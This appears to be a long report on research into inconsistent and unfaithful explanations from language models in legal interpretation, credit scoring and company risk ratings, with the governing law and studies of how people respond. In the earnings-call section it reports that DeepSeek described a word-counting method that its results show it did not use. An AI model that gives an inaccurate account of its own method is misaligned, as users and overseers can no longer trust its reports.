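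The study measured only whether a model leaned towards yes or no. In one dispute, an artist fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and paint leaks through the floor. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water from an internal source. GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, while only 17% of people did. The question emphasised the phrase "internal source". A bathtub is probably an internal source, but paint isn't obviously water. An explanation might have shown whether GPT-4 overlooked the word "water" or read it broadly. A claimant could correct an oversight by pointing to the word, but a broad reading would need an argument.

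Purushothama and colleagues also doubt that models can report how people use a word. They think a model is more likely to imitate what people have written *about* words in dictionaries, textbooks and online discussions. If so, an explanation that begins "ordinary speakers would understand this to mean" may be plausible without being based on any survey of ordinary speech. The conclusion could still be right, as dictionary definitions often are.

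### Opposite conclusions, both well argued

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) comes closest to a comparison of conflicting legal explanations. The researchers took 500 federal appeals in which the judges had split two to one, and had a model summarise the facts and each side's best arguments, with the names changed. They then asked three other models to reason step by step and say which side should win. They gave each model the identical question 20 times, with its settings fixed to make it as predictable as possible.

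Claude 3.5 gave both answers at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model that the researchers couldn't set to be predictable, did so on 14 of 50 questions. These percentages count every question that got both answers, however rarely one of them appeared, so they don't give the chance that two runs will disagree. A model that departs from its usual answer one time in 20 has about a 64% chance of giving both answers within 20 runs ($1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$). If a model favours one party in 14 runs out of 20, as in an example from the paper, two runs will disagree about 42% of the time ($2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3$).

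A legal expert then read pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite conclusions on the same question. The legal analysis was sound throughout, but the answers gave different weight to the competing arguments or interests. One question concerned a restriction on commercial speech, which is lawful only if it goes no further than necessary. The answers described the restriction as meeting this test when they upheld it and as failing it when they sided with the other party.

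So a reviewer who checked the legal reasoning could have approved both answers, which makes the conflict harder to settle than the one in the prednisone case. But experienced judges had also disagreed on these questions, and a model that always gave the same answer would have hidden that disagreement. The paper doesn't report how many pairs the expert read, so errors may have been too rare to appear.

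The study can't show how often contract explanations conflict. The expert's pairs had different conclusions, so they differed in their answers as well as their explanations. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also excluded lawsuits that reach federal court only because the parties come from different states. These cases, including *Snell*, are decided under state law, which governs most American contracts.

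*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on the main legal question in each of 110 divided US Supreme Court cases. When the models were given only the facts and the question, their answers matched the Court's majority 91% of the time.

The researchers then gave each model a profile of an unnamed justice, built from that justice's past opinions, and asked how the justice would answer. The profile covered 14 choices between competing views of law, such as whether law depends on moral principle. For justices who had dissented, the models were right 41% of the time, up from 9% without the profile. For justices who had written the majority opinion, accuracy fell from 91% to 83%. Adding a legal philosophy to the prompt can therefore change the answer, but users who don't add one will usually get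 the majority's view.

That preference for the majority may come partly from memory of the cases, which are famous. Zheng and colleagues withheld the justice's name but not the facts. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme changed the names in their study, and the models agreed with the courts only 46% to 54% of the time. The two studies used different models and courts, so the comparison is only suggestive. But if memory does explain the 91%, a model would have less to guide it on a private contract that no court has interpreted.

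Neither study isolates explanation disagreement, and nobody appears to have published an experiment on contracts that does. One difficulty would be classifying the grounds a model gives for the same reading. When three law-trained annotators labelled the philosophy behind the Supreme Court opinions, any two agreed only 69% of the time.

### Who argues the other side

Lawyers might reply that conflicting explanations are not new to them, since they deal with opposing arguments every day. Two incompatible explanations of a clause help a lawyer draft her own case and anticipate her opponent's. Judges expect each side to choose the arguments that favor it, and if one side relies on a weak explanation, the opposing lawyer has a professional reason to attack it.

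*DRAssist* (Pawar, Apte and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that follows the same pattern to help a human decide car insurance disputes. It names the stronger party, gives a justification, and rates each side's arguments separately as strong or weak. In one Indian case, the insurer said a truck was stolen the day before the policy began, while the owner said it was stolen four days after. The owner won because a court had accepted the police report confirming his account. A decision-maker who sees both arguments knows that the outcome depends on the date of the theft, and would know what to reconsider if new evidence about it appeared.

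This reply is convincing for disputes that reach a court or an arbitrator. But people mostly read contracts when there is no opponent, such as when they sign one, take on a job or decide not to make a claim. Snell ticked "No" before his policy began, when there was no dispute about trampolines. A consumer or small firm that asks a chatbot about a clause may see only one confident reading. If they abandon a good claim because of it, no lawsuit will expose the mistake. No study has measured how often this happens.

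Lawyers can also be misled. Newsom worried about accepting ChatGPT's definition of "landscaping" merely because it matched his own view, and asked a second model partly for that reason. A busy lawyer who gets the explanation she hoped for on the first attempt may not look for another. Newsom advises trying different questions and several models, and reporting the range of results.

Professional rules don't let a lawyer pass responsibility for a reading to the model. Each US state sets its own rules, most of them based on the American Bar Association's Model Rules. The Model Rules require lawyers to be competent, exercise independent judgement, and explain a matter well enough for the client to make informed decisions. Under the association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), which applies these rules to generative AI, a lawyer needs a reasonable understanding of what the tool can and can't do, and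 must check its output as thoroughly as the tool and the task require.

Courts have mostly caught careless use of AI through invented cases, which anyone can expose by looking them up. A reading that rests on the wrong ground is harder to catch, because every source it cites may be real. Snell's lawyer could check ChatGPT's account of "landscaping" against five dictionaries and still miss the application form, unless she also read the whole policy and found out what Alabama law adds to it. She would then need to tell Snell which ground his case depends on and what would change the answer, which no lawyer is obliged to do for someone who asks a chatbot directly.

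## How could conflicting explanations mislead a credit or risk decision?

Unlike Snell's lawyer, who could read the policy, someone refused a loan usually can't inspect the model behind the refusal, so the lender's short list of reasons may be all the applicant has to act on.

A lender can use a language model in three ways. It can give the model an applicant's details and ask how likely the applicant is to repay. It can keep a conventional scoring model and use the language model to put that model's attributions into words. When the borrower is a company, the lender can have the language model read the company's documents and rate its risks.

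### When the language model scores the applicant

Two papers by largely the same team used the same method to test language models as scorers. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) covered Polish company bankruptcies, American consumer loans and the expiry of financial licences in Hong Kong. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) examined the consumer loans in more detail. In both, small open models read a list of facts about each case and returned a probability. The researchers then applied SHAP to the models themselves for 250 cases per dataset.

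They also gave each model the name of every feature and asked whether that feature's impact on the prediction would be positive, negative or neutral. To derive comparable labels from SHAP, the first study correlated each feature's SHAP scores with its values. A correlation above 0.1 counted as positive, one below −0.1 as negative, and anything in between as neutral. The table shows how often the model's answer matched the SHAP label, averaged over the three datasets.

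| Model | Direction only | Direction with a brief reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.6% | 47.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.9% | 37.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.0% | 29.4% |

Picking one of the three answers at random would match 33% of the time. The fairer baseline may be higher, because if few features were neutral by the SHAP measure, guessing between "positive" and "negative" would match almost half the time. Asking for a reason raised every model's average match but lowered the match in four of the 12 combinations of model and dataset.

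The wording of the question may explain some of the mismatch. For the Polish companies, "positive" was supposed to mean that a higher value made bankruptcy more likely. A model could easily have called profit "positive" because profit is good for a company, or because it is useful to know. When it gave no reasons, Qwen matched SHAP on only three of the 20 bankruptcy features, about half of what guessing would achieve, as we'd expect if it often misread the word. AlMarri and colleagues suggest instead that the models based their answers on words in the feature names, such as "cash" or "liabilities", and not on how they used the numbers. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

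A bigger limitation is that the questions were about general effects, such as how income affects repayment, whereas a refused applicant wants to know how her own income affected her score. The loan study also prompted the models for a short explanation of each applicant's probability, but it reports no comparison of those explanations with SHAP. The models had only 3 to 9 billion parameters and date from 2024, so we can infer little from the percentages about the strongest current systems.

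The language models also predicted loan outcomes less well than LightGBM, a conventional model that combines many decision trees. The data covered about 396,000 loans that LendingClub, an online lending platform, issued between 2007 and 2016. LightGBM's ROC-AUC was 0.73, meaning that it gave a randomly chosen repaid loan a higher score than a randomly chosen defaulted loan 73% of the time. The three language models scored between 0.61 and 0.67, where random guessing would score 0.5. A lender with enough past loans to train LightGBM would have little reason to replace it with one of these language models.

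A higher interest rate also raised the predicted chance of repayment in LightGBM but lowered it in all three language models. LightGBM isn't necessarily wrong, although the language models' result sounds more sensible because lenders charge risky borrowers more. The data also include LendingClub's grade for each loan, from A1 to G5, which carries much of the same information as the rate. Once LightGBM has used the grade, the rate may add only a small correction, and Brunet and colleagues showed that equally good models can give correlated features opposite signs. Two lenders using different models could therefore turn down the same person and disagree about whether the interest rate counted against her. Neither explanation would help her much, because the platform sets the rate.

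The loan study's most direct example of a false self-explanation is weak evidence either way, because two of the reported findings seem to conflict. All three language models answered that a higher debt-to-income ratio makes repayment less likely. AlMarri and colleagues first report that this answer matched SHAP for all three models, but then report that Gemma's SHAP scores were positive at high ratios, which contradicts its answer. Perhaps the effect was negative over most of the range and reversed at the top, but the text doesn't explain this.

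### When the language model writes up another model's reasons

Lenders can avoid the problem of self-explanation by leaving the scoring to a conventional model and giving the language model that model's attributions. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, tested the simplest version of this. They gave GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash a ranked list of features for a loan and asked for the ranking back. The only mistake in 3,000 runs was Claude changing "Number of Delinquencies in Past 2 Years" to "Past 2 Months". But the models only had to copy a list of names, so the test doesn't show whether they would correctly state the direction of each factor's effect in a paragraph.

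The same language models did badly without the ranking. Geng and colleagues gave them the applicant's data and the predicted probability, and asked for the four most important of 24 features. On average, between 6% and 23% of the features they named were in the true top four, depending on the language model and the scoring model. Choosing at random would give about 17%. Two worked examples in the prompt raised the best result to 52%.

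Part of the failure may come from the reference list. For one of the two scoring models, a logistic regression, Geng and colleagues multiplied each coefficient by the applicant's value without first subtracting the average applicant's value. A feature that contributes a lot to everyone's score can then rank first even if this applicant's value is ordinary. A language model that instead named what was unusual about her would lose marks for a sensible answer.

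Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, checked a full written explanation. They trained a scoring model on a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications and merged its SHAP and LIME scores into one list. They then gave the applicant's profile and the top four factors, with the direction of each one's effect, to phi-2, a small Microsoft language model with 2.7 billion parameters.

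The applicant was 34, earned $92,000 a year, rented his home and wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The scoring model estimated his chance of default at 94%. The table compares the merged attributions with the explanation phi-2 generated.

| Factor | Attribution | Effect on risk | Effect according to phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | +0.330 | Raised it | Not mentioned |
| Renting | +0.118 | Raised it | Raised it |
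| Venture purpose | −0.072 | Lowered it | Raised it |
| Income | −0.057 | Lowered it | Raised it |
| Age | −0.009 | Lowered it | Raised it |

The explanation reversed three factors and left out the most important one. It read fluently and gave the correct risk level, so a busy reader would have had no obvious reason to doubt it. Pratama and Tseng think phi-2 relied on its general associations, such as the idea that ventures are risky, when the attributions contradicted them. In their introduction, they count all three reversed factors among the four that phi-2 received, but their detailed analysis shows that age wasn't one of the four.

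The reversal on income is debatable. His income lowered his risk compared with other applicants, but he was asking for a full year's pay, and it would be fair to call his income too low for that loan. The attribution and the sentence could be based on different comparisons, as with the two scores for "not" in "not bad". Leaving out the loan amount is much harder to defend, because asking for less money is the obvious thing for him to try and nothing in the explanation suggests it.

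Pratama and Tseng stress that one audited case can't establish a failure rate. Phi-2 is also very small by current standards, and the larger models in Geng and colleagues' study copied their lists almost perfectly. Still, the case shows that a model may not reproduce the right directions in its prose even when the prompt supplies them.

SHAP and LIME disagreed before phi-2 wrote its explanation. They shared eight of their top ten features but ordered those eight quite differently (the rank correlation, Kendall's tau, was 0.43 and not statistically significant). LIME's top feature was only eleventh under SHAP. Merging the two lists produced a third ranking that neither method had given, and phi-2 turned it into a single confident paragraph. A loan officer reading that paragraph couldn't tell that the two methods had disagreed.

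Another of Pratama and Tseng's warnings is less convincing. Income pushed risk in its more common direction for only 53% of the 100 applicants they examined, which they compare to a coin flip. But SHAP compares each applicant with a typical one, so even a perfectly consistent model would count high incomes in applicants' favour and low incomes against them. That could easily produce a nearly even split. To show that the direction is unreliable, they would need to recompute it several times for the same applicant.

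### When the language model rates a company

A lender assessing a company may use a language model to summarise what its managers say about risk. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) studied 1,946 earnings calls from 2024, in which managers of large American companies answered analysts' questions. Seven models from different developers scored the same transcripts on 13 measures, including sentiment, uncertainty and political risk, and wrote a short justification for their scores. The measures were designed for research, but a lender could easily use similar ones in a credit rating.

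The average rank correlation between pairs of models was 0.52. It was highest for sentiment, at 0.85, and was 0.32 for integrity, one of the measures of company culture. On average, about a third of the variation in scores came from differences between calls that the models agreed on. Another third came from some models generally scoring higher than others, and the rest came from differences in how models scored particular calls.

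Newer models agree more, though not completely. Boustanifar and Mansouri repeated three measures on 250 calls, using the September 2026 successors of the OpenAI and Google models.

| Measure | Correlation, earlier models | Correlation, newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Clarity of managers' answers | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Share of specific terms | 0.37 | 0.61 |

The justifications are more relevant here than the scores, because differences in scores are disagreements about answers rather than explanations. For sentiment, the justifications differed more than the scores did. Their average similarity in meaning was 0.69, where 1 would be identical. That figure is hard to interpret because the managers' answers ran to about 3,900 words per call, so two models could quote different passages to support the same correct score. Across all the measures, models with more similar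 justifications also tended to give closer scores.

In November 2024, managers at the retailer Best Buy discussed import tariffs on a call. OpenAI's model gave the call a political-risk score of 0.75 and cited the tariffs. Qwen gave it 0.00, and its justification mentioned the tariffs as part of a discussion of supply chains and promotions. Both models used the same passage, but only OpenAI's classified the tariffs as political risk.

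Qwen's justification is misleading in another way. It reads like a judgement about Best Buy, but Qwen gave a score of zero to more than 99% of the calls. The prompt told the models to return zero unless the text explicitly referred to political risk, and Qwen apparently applied this strictly. A credit analyst who saw only the Best Buy justification could not tell that almost any company would have received the same score. If the bank then switched to OpenAI's model, Best Buy's political risk score would jump without any change in its business.

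DeepSeek gave a stranger explanation for the measure that should have been easiest. The models had to count specific terms, such as names and dates, and divide by the total number of words. DeepSeek wrote that it estimated the number of words by dividing the number of characters by 4.5. For a typical call of perhaps 22,000 characters, that would give almost 5,000 words, which is too high but not absurd. Yet DeepSeek's totals were only about a tenth of the true count, so either it badly misjudged the number of characters or it didn't use the method it described.

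An analyst can't find the doubtful scores by looking at the models' stated confidence. When Boustanifar and Mansouri kept only the cases where both models in a pair were relatively confident, the average correlation fell from 0.52 to 0.48. Human analysts and investors didn't disagree more after calls on which the models disagreed. The models' disagreement therefore seems to come largely from the models themselves, and is poor evidence that a company's prospects are unclear.

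### Who acts on the wrong reason

The 34-year-old applicant might read phi-2's explanation and reapply for the same $92,000 with a different purpose. According to the attributions, this would remove a factor that had slightly helped him and keep the one that hurt him most. He would probably lose time, and another application can lower a credit score.

Even a correct attribution might not save a rejected applicant from wasted effort. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) rates each feature by how likely a person is to get a different decision by changing it, within the limits of what they can actually change. For people refused credit, it compares the highest-scoring features with the top four from SHAP and LIME, and finds that SHAP and LIME can highlight uninformative or misleading features. An applicant could get the same list from both methods and still work on something that would never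 have changed the decision.

A loan officer faces a different risk, because she can overrule the model. Suppose she reads that the venture made the loan risky, but she knows that the applicant already has a large signed order from a customer. She might reasonably dismiss that reason and approve the full amount. But the main factor in the model's assessment was the size of the loan, and the false explanation has led her to overrule the model without considering that.

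The loan officer could also overturn a sound refusal. US law lets lenders use an applicant's age only in limited ways, so an officer who sees age listed as a reason may suspect discrimination and reverse the decision. In this case, the attributions gave age almost no weight, and that small weight favoured the applicant. Nobody appears to have tested loan officers with two conflicting explanations of a language model's output, so it isn't known how often either mistake happens.

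Larger banks also employ validators, who check a model independently of the people who built it. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, telling banks to assess whether a model's design is sound and to compare its predictions with actual outcomes. A validator might ask a language model how it treats debt-to-income ratios, receive a textbook answer, and count it as evidence of a sound design. AlMarri and colleagues argue against doing so, and treat mismatches on the most important features as a red flag wherever policy requires reasons for each feature.

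A validator might also approve a bad system because it passed the wrong test. If she repeated Geng and colleagues' copying exercise, she would learn that a model can reproduce a list, and might then approve it for writing letters to applicants. But the exercise doesn't test the prose, which is where Phi-2 failed. Still, a validator is better placed than an applicant or a loan officer to benefit from conflicting explanations, because she can test the model before any customer is affected.

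### Which explanation the law wants

US law is fairly clear that a lender's reasons for an adverse credit decision must be accurate, but it gives much less guidance on how to identify them. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) summarises when the duty to give reasons applies under Regulation B, the main rule on the subject. Adverse actions include refusing credit on roughly the terms requested, closing an account, worsening its terms, or refusing to raise a credit limit. The lender must then give its reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them.

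The lender must give her the specific, principal reasons for its decision. It isn't enough to tell her she failed its internal standards or didn't score enough points. The official commentary adds that the reasons must relate to factors the system actually scored and the lender can't leave out a principal reason. It also suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) concludes from the rule and its purpose that the explanation has to be faithful to the model. A notice based on phi-2's explanation would fail that standard because it would omit the loan amount.

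But the commentary allows more than one way of choosing the principal reasons. A lender can compare the applicant with people who only just passed, or with all applicants, and list the factors on which she fell furthest behind. These two approved methods can disagree. In an invented scorecard with a pass mark of 100, a refused applicant has 75 points:

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
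|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 28 | 40 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 42 | 38 |
| Card balances | 25 | 32 | 37 |
| Total | 75 | 102 | 115 |

Compared with people who barely passed, a rejected applicant is 12 points behind on credit history, 8 on income and 7 on card balances, so a lender giving two reasons would cite credit history and income. Compared with everyone, she is 20 points behind on income, 12 on card balances and 8 on credit history, so the lender would cite income and card balances. Both notices would be accurate, and the lender wouldn't have to tell her which comparison it made.

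Modern versions of this idea have the same freedom. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) calculates reasons by comparing the refused applicant with people who passed. It swaps in her characteristics a group at a time and averages each group's Shapley value over the people chosen for comparison:

$$C_j(x) = \sum_r \omega_r\,\phi_j(x,r).$$

Here $\phi_j(x,r)$ is the contribution of group $j$ when applicant $x$ is compared with person $r$, and $\omega_r$ is the weight given to person $r$. The lender has to choose the people to compare against, their weights and the groups. A group's score generally doesn't equal the sum of the scores its features would get separately, so treating several debt figures as one reason can change which reason ranks first.

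Testing the finished list for faithfulness doesn't settle the matter either. Shanklin and colleagues show that common tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. For a set of reasons $R$, and a model score $s(x)$ that is higher when the model favours refusal more strongly, two of these tests are

$$\text{Sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x_R), \qquad \text{Comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x_{\setminus R}).$$

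Sufficiency measures how far the score drops when the input contains only the listed reasons, so a small drop is good. Comprehensiveness measures the drop when those reasons are removed, and a larger one is better.

Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose risk is above 60%. An applicant has a past bankruptcy, a low income and a large loan request, and the model estimates her risk at 90%. The lender removes a factor by replacing its value with that of a typical approved applicant.

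| Factors that remain | Risk |
|---|---|
| All three | 90% |
| Bankruptcy only | 50% |
| Large loan only | 30% |
| Low income and large loan | 85% |
| Bankruptcy and low income | 55% |

The bankruptcy is the main reason when measured by sufficiency, because on its own it keeps the risk at 50%, while the large loan keeps it at only 30%. The loan is the main reason when measured by comprehensiveness, because removing it cuts the risk to 55%, while removing the bankruptcy leaves it at 85%. The applicant would surely prefer to hear about the loan, since a smaller one would get her approved and she can't undo a bankruptcy. The lender could list all three factors here, but a real file may contain dozens.

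Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of a notice can justify some of these choices but leave others unsettled. They examine a US bank's proposal to choose reasons by their average Shapley contribution, and conclude that the rules support only parts of the method. Regulation B was written for several purposes, including exposing discrimination and helping people improve their applications, and one list of reasons may not serve both equally well.

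Even a list of reasons that is faithful to the model can omit a cause of the decision. Pratama and Tseng's scoring model relied heavily on a loan grade and hardly used the record of past defaults, which ranked sixteenth of 17 inputs, but past defaults influence the grade. Pratama and Tseng write that a notice that left them out could be "accurate about the model and still misleading about the decision". An applicant who learned only that her grade was poor wouldn't know that an old default had contributed to it, or that the record of the default might be an error she could correct.

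In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, stated that a lender can't excuse a vague notice by pointing to the complexity of its algorithm. In a 2023 circular, it added that a lender can't tick the closest item on the sample form if that item isn't the real reason. Circulars are guidance that the bureau can withdraw, so a lender should check their status before relying on them. The duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, and doesn't depend on the circulars.

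European law leans towards explanations that show how different data would have changed a decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula wouldn't be enough. The court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, it has to show it to a court or regulator, which decides how much she can see.

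For the applicant with the bankruptcy, a European explanation of this kind could be that a smaller loan would have been approved, while an American notice could list the bankruptcy first. Both would be true, and a bank operating in both places might produce both from the same model. Even under the court's suggestion, the lender can still choose which explanation to give, since many such statements can be true of the same applicant, as Bordt and colleagues found.

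Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation when a decision that relies on certain high-risk systems has legal or similarly serious effects on a person. These include systems that assess an individual's creditworthiness. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, to the extent that other EU law doesn't already give that right. The loan officer's reasoning would therefore matter too. If she overruled the model because she misunderstood why it had flagged the application, an honest account of the decision would have to include her mistake, however well the bank had explained the model.

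An amendment has delayed the Act's main duties for these high-risk systems until December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so lenders should check whether the delay also applies to it.

Companies have weaker rights to an explanation than individuals. The EU rules on automated decisions protect only individuals, so a business that a model rates as politically risky couldn't use them to ask why. Regulation B covers business borrowers, but a large company generally gets written reasons only if it asks for them. Even then, a reason such as "political risk" wouldn't show that another model had found no political risk in the same discussion of tariffs.

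## How do people respond when explanations disagree?

People who see conflicting explanations often choose the one they already prefer, and many don't notice the conflict. Noticing a conflict can stop some of them from accepting a wrong answer, but whether it also makes them reject right answers is much less clear.

The evidence comes mainly from data scientists, students and paid online study participants, because no one appears to have run experiments on conflicting explanations with doctors, lawyers or loan officers yet.

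### How specialists choose between explanations

Machine learning specialists should be well placed to handle conflicting explanations, since they know how the methods work. After their interviews, Krishna and colleagues ran an online study with 25 specialists, 13 from universities and 12 from companies. Twelve of the 25 had also been interviewed.

Each participant saw five pairs of explanations of predictions by a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants. Each pair showed how two methods scored the same seven features for one defendant. Participants were told to assume that the network had correctly predicted a high risk of reoffending, so they only had to decide which explanation to believe.

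In 68% of responses, specialists judged that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. That figure doesn't show how common disagreement is, because Krishna and colleagues had picked pairs that scored as strongly conflicting on their own measures. More surprisingly, in the other 32% of responses, specialists said that these explanations mostly or completely agreed. They may have ignored swaps between features with tiny scores. The researchers conclude that their measures align closely with human judgement, but this result suggests a looser match.

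Participants who saw any disagreement then chose which explanation they would rely on, or answered "it depends". They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the conflicts that involved it, and Gradient×Input in only 7.0%. For most pairs, participants reached no consensus.

Of the reasons participants gave, 33% were about the method in general, such as its theory or how recently it was published. In another 32%, participants said that one explanation fitted their intuition better, and in 23% they said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Some of these reasons have technical merit. For example, one participant distrusted gradients because they describe a model only very close to the case in question. But none of the three kinds of reason involves testing what the network would do if this defendant's record were different.

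Choosing between explanations by intuition is particularly risky, because explanations are most valuable when they show that a model works in an unexpected way. One participant noticed that Gradient×Input gave weight only to sensitive features such as age and race, and thought this could indicate bias in the data. If the network did rely on those features, anyone who chose a more sensible-looking explanation would have discarded evidence of that reliance.

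The study's best-known figure, 86%, represents only 12 people. The researchers asked the 20 participants who had used explanation methods at work how they dealt with conflicting explanations there. Nineteen answered, and 14 of those had met such conflicts. Half of the 14 relied on personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method or the one that was easiest to implement. Another 36% had no clear way of deciding, and these two groups make up the 86%. The other two people proposed measuring how closely each explanation matched the model.

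The study had no independent check on which explanation was more faithful, so we can't tell whether anyone chose well. These participants knew the methods but still didn't agree on which explanation to believe. A loan officer would know less about the methods but might know more about the applicant.

### When an explanation contradicts itself

Chatbot users rarely compare two attribution methods, but they come across explanations that contradict themselves. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied how people react to such explanations. They first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer three questions each.

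ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of the 48 attempts, and participants ended up agreeing with the wrong answer in nine of those. When they spotted a contradiction, they often kept asking questions. One participant asked whether Tesla's first car came out before Dropbox was founded. ChatGPT dated the car to 2008 and later to 2006. The participant spent three more rounds checking individual facts and got the right answer.

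The participants then repeated the questions with a list of suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT why its answer might be wrong. They changed their final answer in only three of 47 attempts, each time from wrong to right. Their confidence rose in 19 attempts and fell in eight. One reason they gave for feeling more confident was that ChatGPT had repeated its answer.

Kim and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment with 308 American adults. Each person answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, with help from a fictional AI system called Theta. Theta was right half the time, but the researchers didn't tell participants this. They had prepared Theta's responses with ChatGPT, and varied whether each one included an explanation and links to sources. They chose obscure questions that fewer than half of pilot study participants had answered correctly.

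| What came with Theta's answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column averages participants' accuracy when Theta was right and when it was wrong. Explanations made people accept more right answers, but also more wrong ones. Sources alone led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. When Theta gave neither, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, probably because the researchers had chosen questions that most people intuitively get wrong.

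Explanations also made people less likely to ask follow-up questions. When Theta was wrong and gave no sources, 65.3% of participants wrote a follow-up question if they saw only the answer, compared with 27.6% if they also saw an explanation. A satisfying first explanation therefore makes people less likely to discover that the model would give different reasons if asked again.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. It also answered that skin contains a higher percentage of water than the lungs, but gave figures of 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. In the third case, it answered that all mammals except the platypus give birth to live young, then mentioned echidnas, which also lay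 eggs.

Participants accepted 83.3% of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent and 69.7% when it was contradictory. Because each question had only two possible answers, rejecting the wrong one meant giving the right one, so their accuracy on these questions was 16.7% and 30.3%, respectively.

So the contradictions seem to have helped, but most people still accepted the wrong answer. They also rated the contradictory explanations 5.13 out of 7 as justifications, not far below the 5.59 they gave the consistent ones. We can make a rough estimate of how many people noticed. Suppose that everyone who noticed a contradiction rejected the answer, and everyone else behaved as if the explanation were consistent. Then the share who noticed would be

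$$1 - \frac{69.7}{83.3} \approx 0.16,$$

or about one reader in six. The true share would be higher if some people noticed the contradiction and accepted the answer anyway.

People who saw no explanation accepted about 73% of wrong answers, averaged over responses with and without sources, compared with 69.7% for people who saw contradictory explanations. With 155 contradictory responses in the data, a gap that small could easily be chance. The contradictions may therefore have done little more than cancel the extra trust that an explanation usually adds.

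Even the difference in how people responded to consistent and contradictory explanations may not be due to the contradictions. The researchers didn't assign contradictions at random, and the three questions that had them may have differed in other ways. For example, people may have found a wrong answer about Brazil less believable than the other wrong answers even without a contradiction. No right answer came with a contradictory explanation, so the experiment can't show whether contradictions would have made people doubt right answers too.

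These contradictions were also unusually easy to use. In all three cases, the explanation contained the fact that showed the answer was wrong, so a reader who noticed the contradiction could also resolve it. The explanations were under 180 words and needed no special knowledge. Kim and colleagues warn that a contradiction may have little or no effect in a long or technical response. In the prednisone case, the two explanations agree on the diagnosis, so a doctor who noticed the conflict would learn only that one account of the patient's glucose is wrong.

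Kim and colleagues compare their findings with a smaller fact-checking study by Si and colleagues, which had 16 people in each group. That study also found that explanations made people rely more on a language model, even when the model was wrong, and that inconsistencies could reduce this overreliance. With groups that small, the size of the effect is uncertain, but its direction matches what Kim and colleagues found.

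### When a second model argues for the opposite answer

Designers can deliberately create disagreement between explanations. Reingold, Shen and Talati (2024), in *Dissenting Explanations*, compare this to a courtroom, where a judge hears both sides before deciding. They asked 178 people recruited online to sort 20 hotel reviews into genuine and fake. Paid writers who had seen only the hotel's name and website wrote the fakes. People find this task difficult, and in an earlier study their accuracy without help was no more than 62%.

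Everyone saw the same model's predictions, which were right for 12 reviews and wrong for eight. The four groups, of about 45 people each, differed in what else they saw:

| Group | What participants saw besides the prediction |
|---|---|
| Prediction only | Nothing |
| One explanation | The words that supported the prediction, highlighted by LIME |
| Dissent | The same highlights, plus a second model's opposite prediction and the words that supported it |
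| Both sides, one model | The first model's evidence for and against its own prediction |

The dissenting explanation comes from a model that gives a different answer, so this experiment tests answer disagreement and explanation disagreement together.

People in the dissent group accepted significantly fewer of the eight wrong predictions than people who saw one explanation. They also accepted fewer than people who saw both sides from one model, so the effect isn't simply a result of seeing more highlighted words or some evidence against the prediction. However, the second model's explanation may not have caused the effect. No group saw that model's prediction without its highlights, and knowing that another model disagreed may have been enough.

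A cautious designer would also want to know what happened to the right predictions. The groups' overall accuracy didn't differ significantly. Reingold and colleagues reason that if people had only started to reject more right predictions, their accuracy would have dropped. But it would hardly have changed if they had become equally suspicious of right and wrong ones. Let $a$ be the share of right predictions that a person accepts, and $o$ the share of wrong ones. Then

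$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{12a + 8(1-o)}{20}.$$

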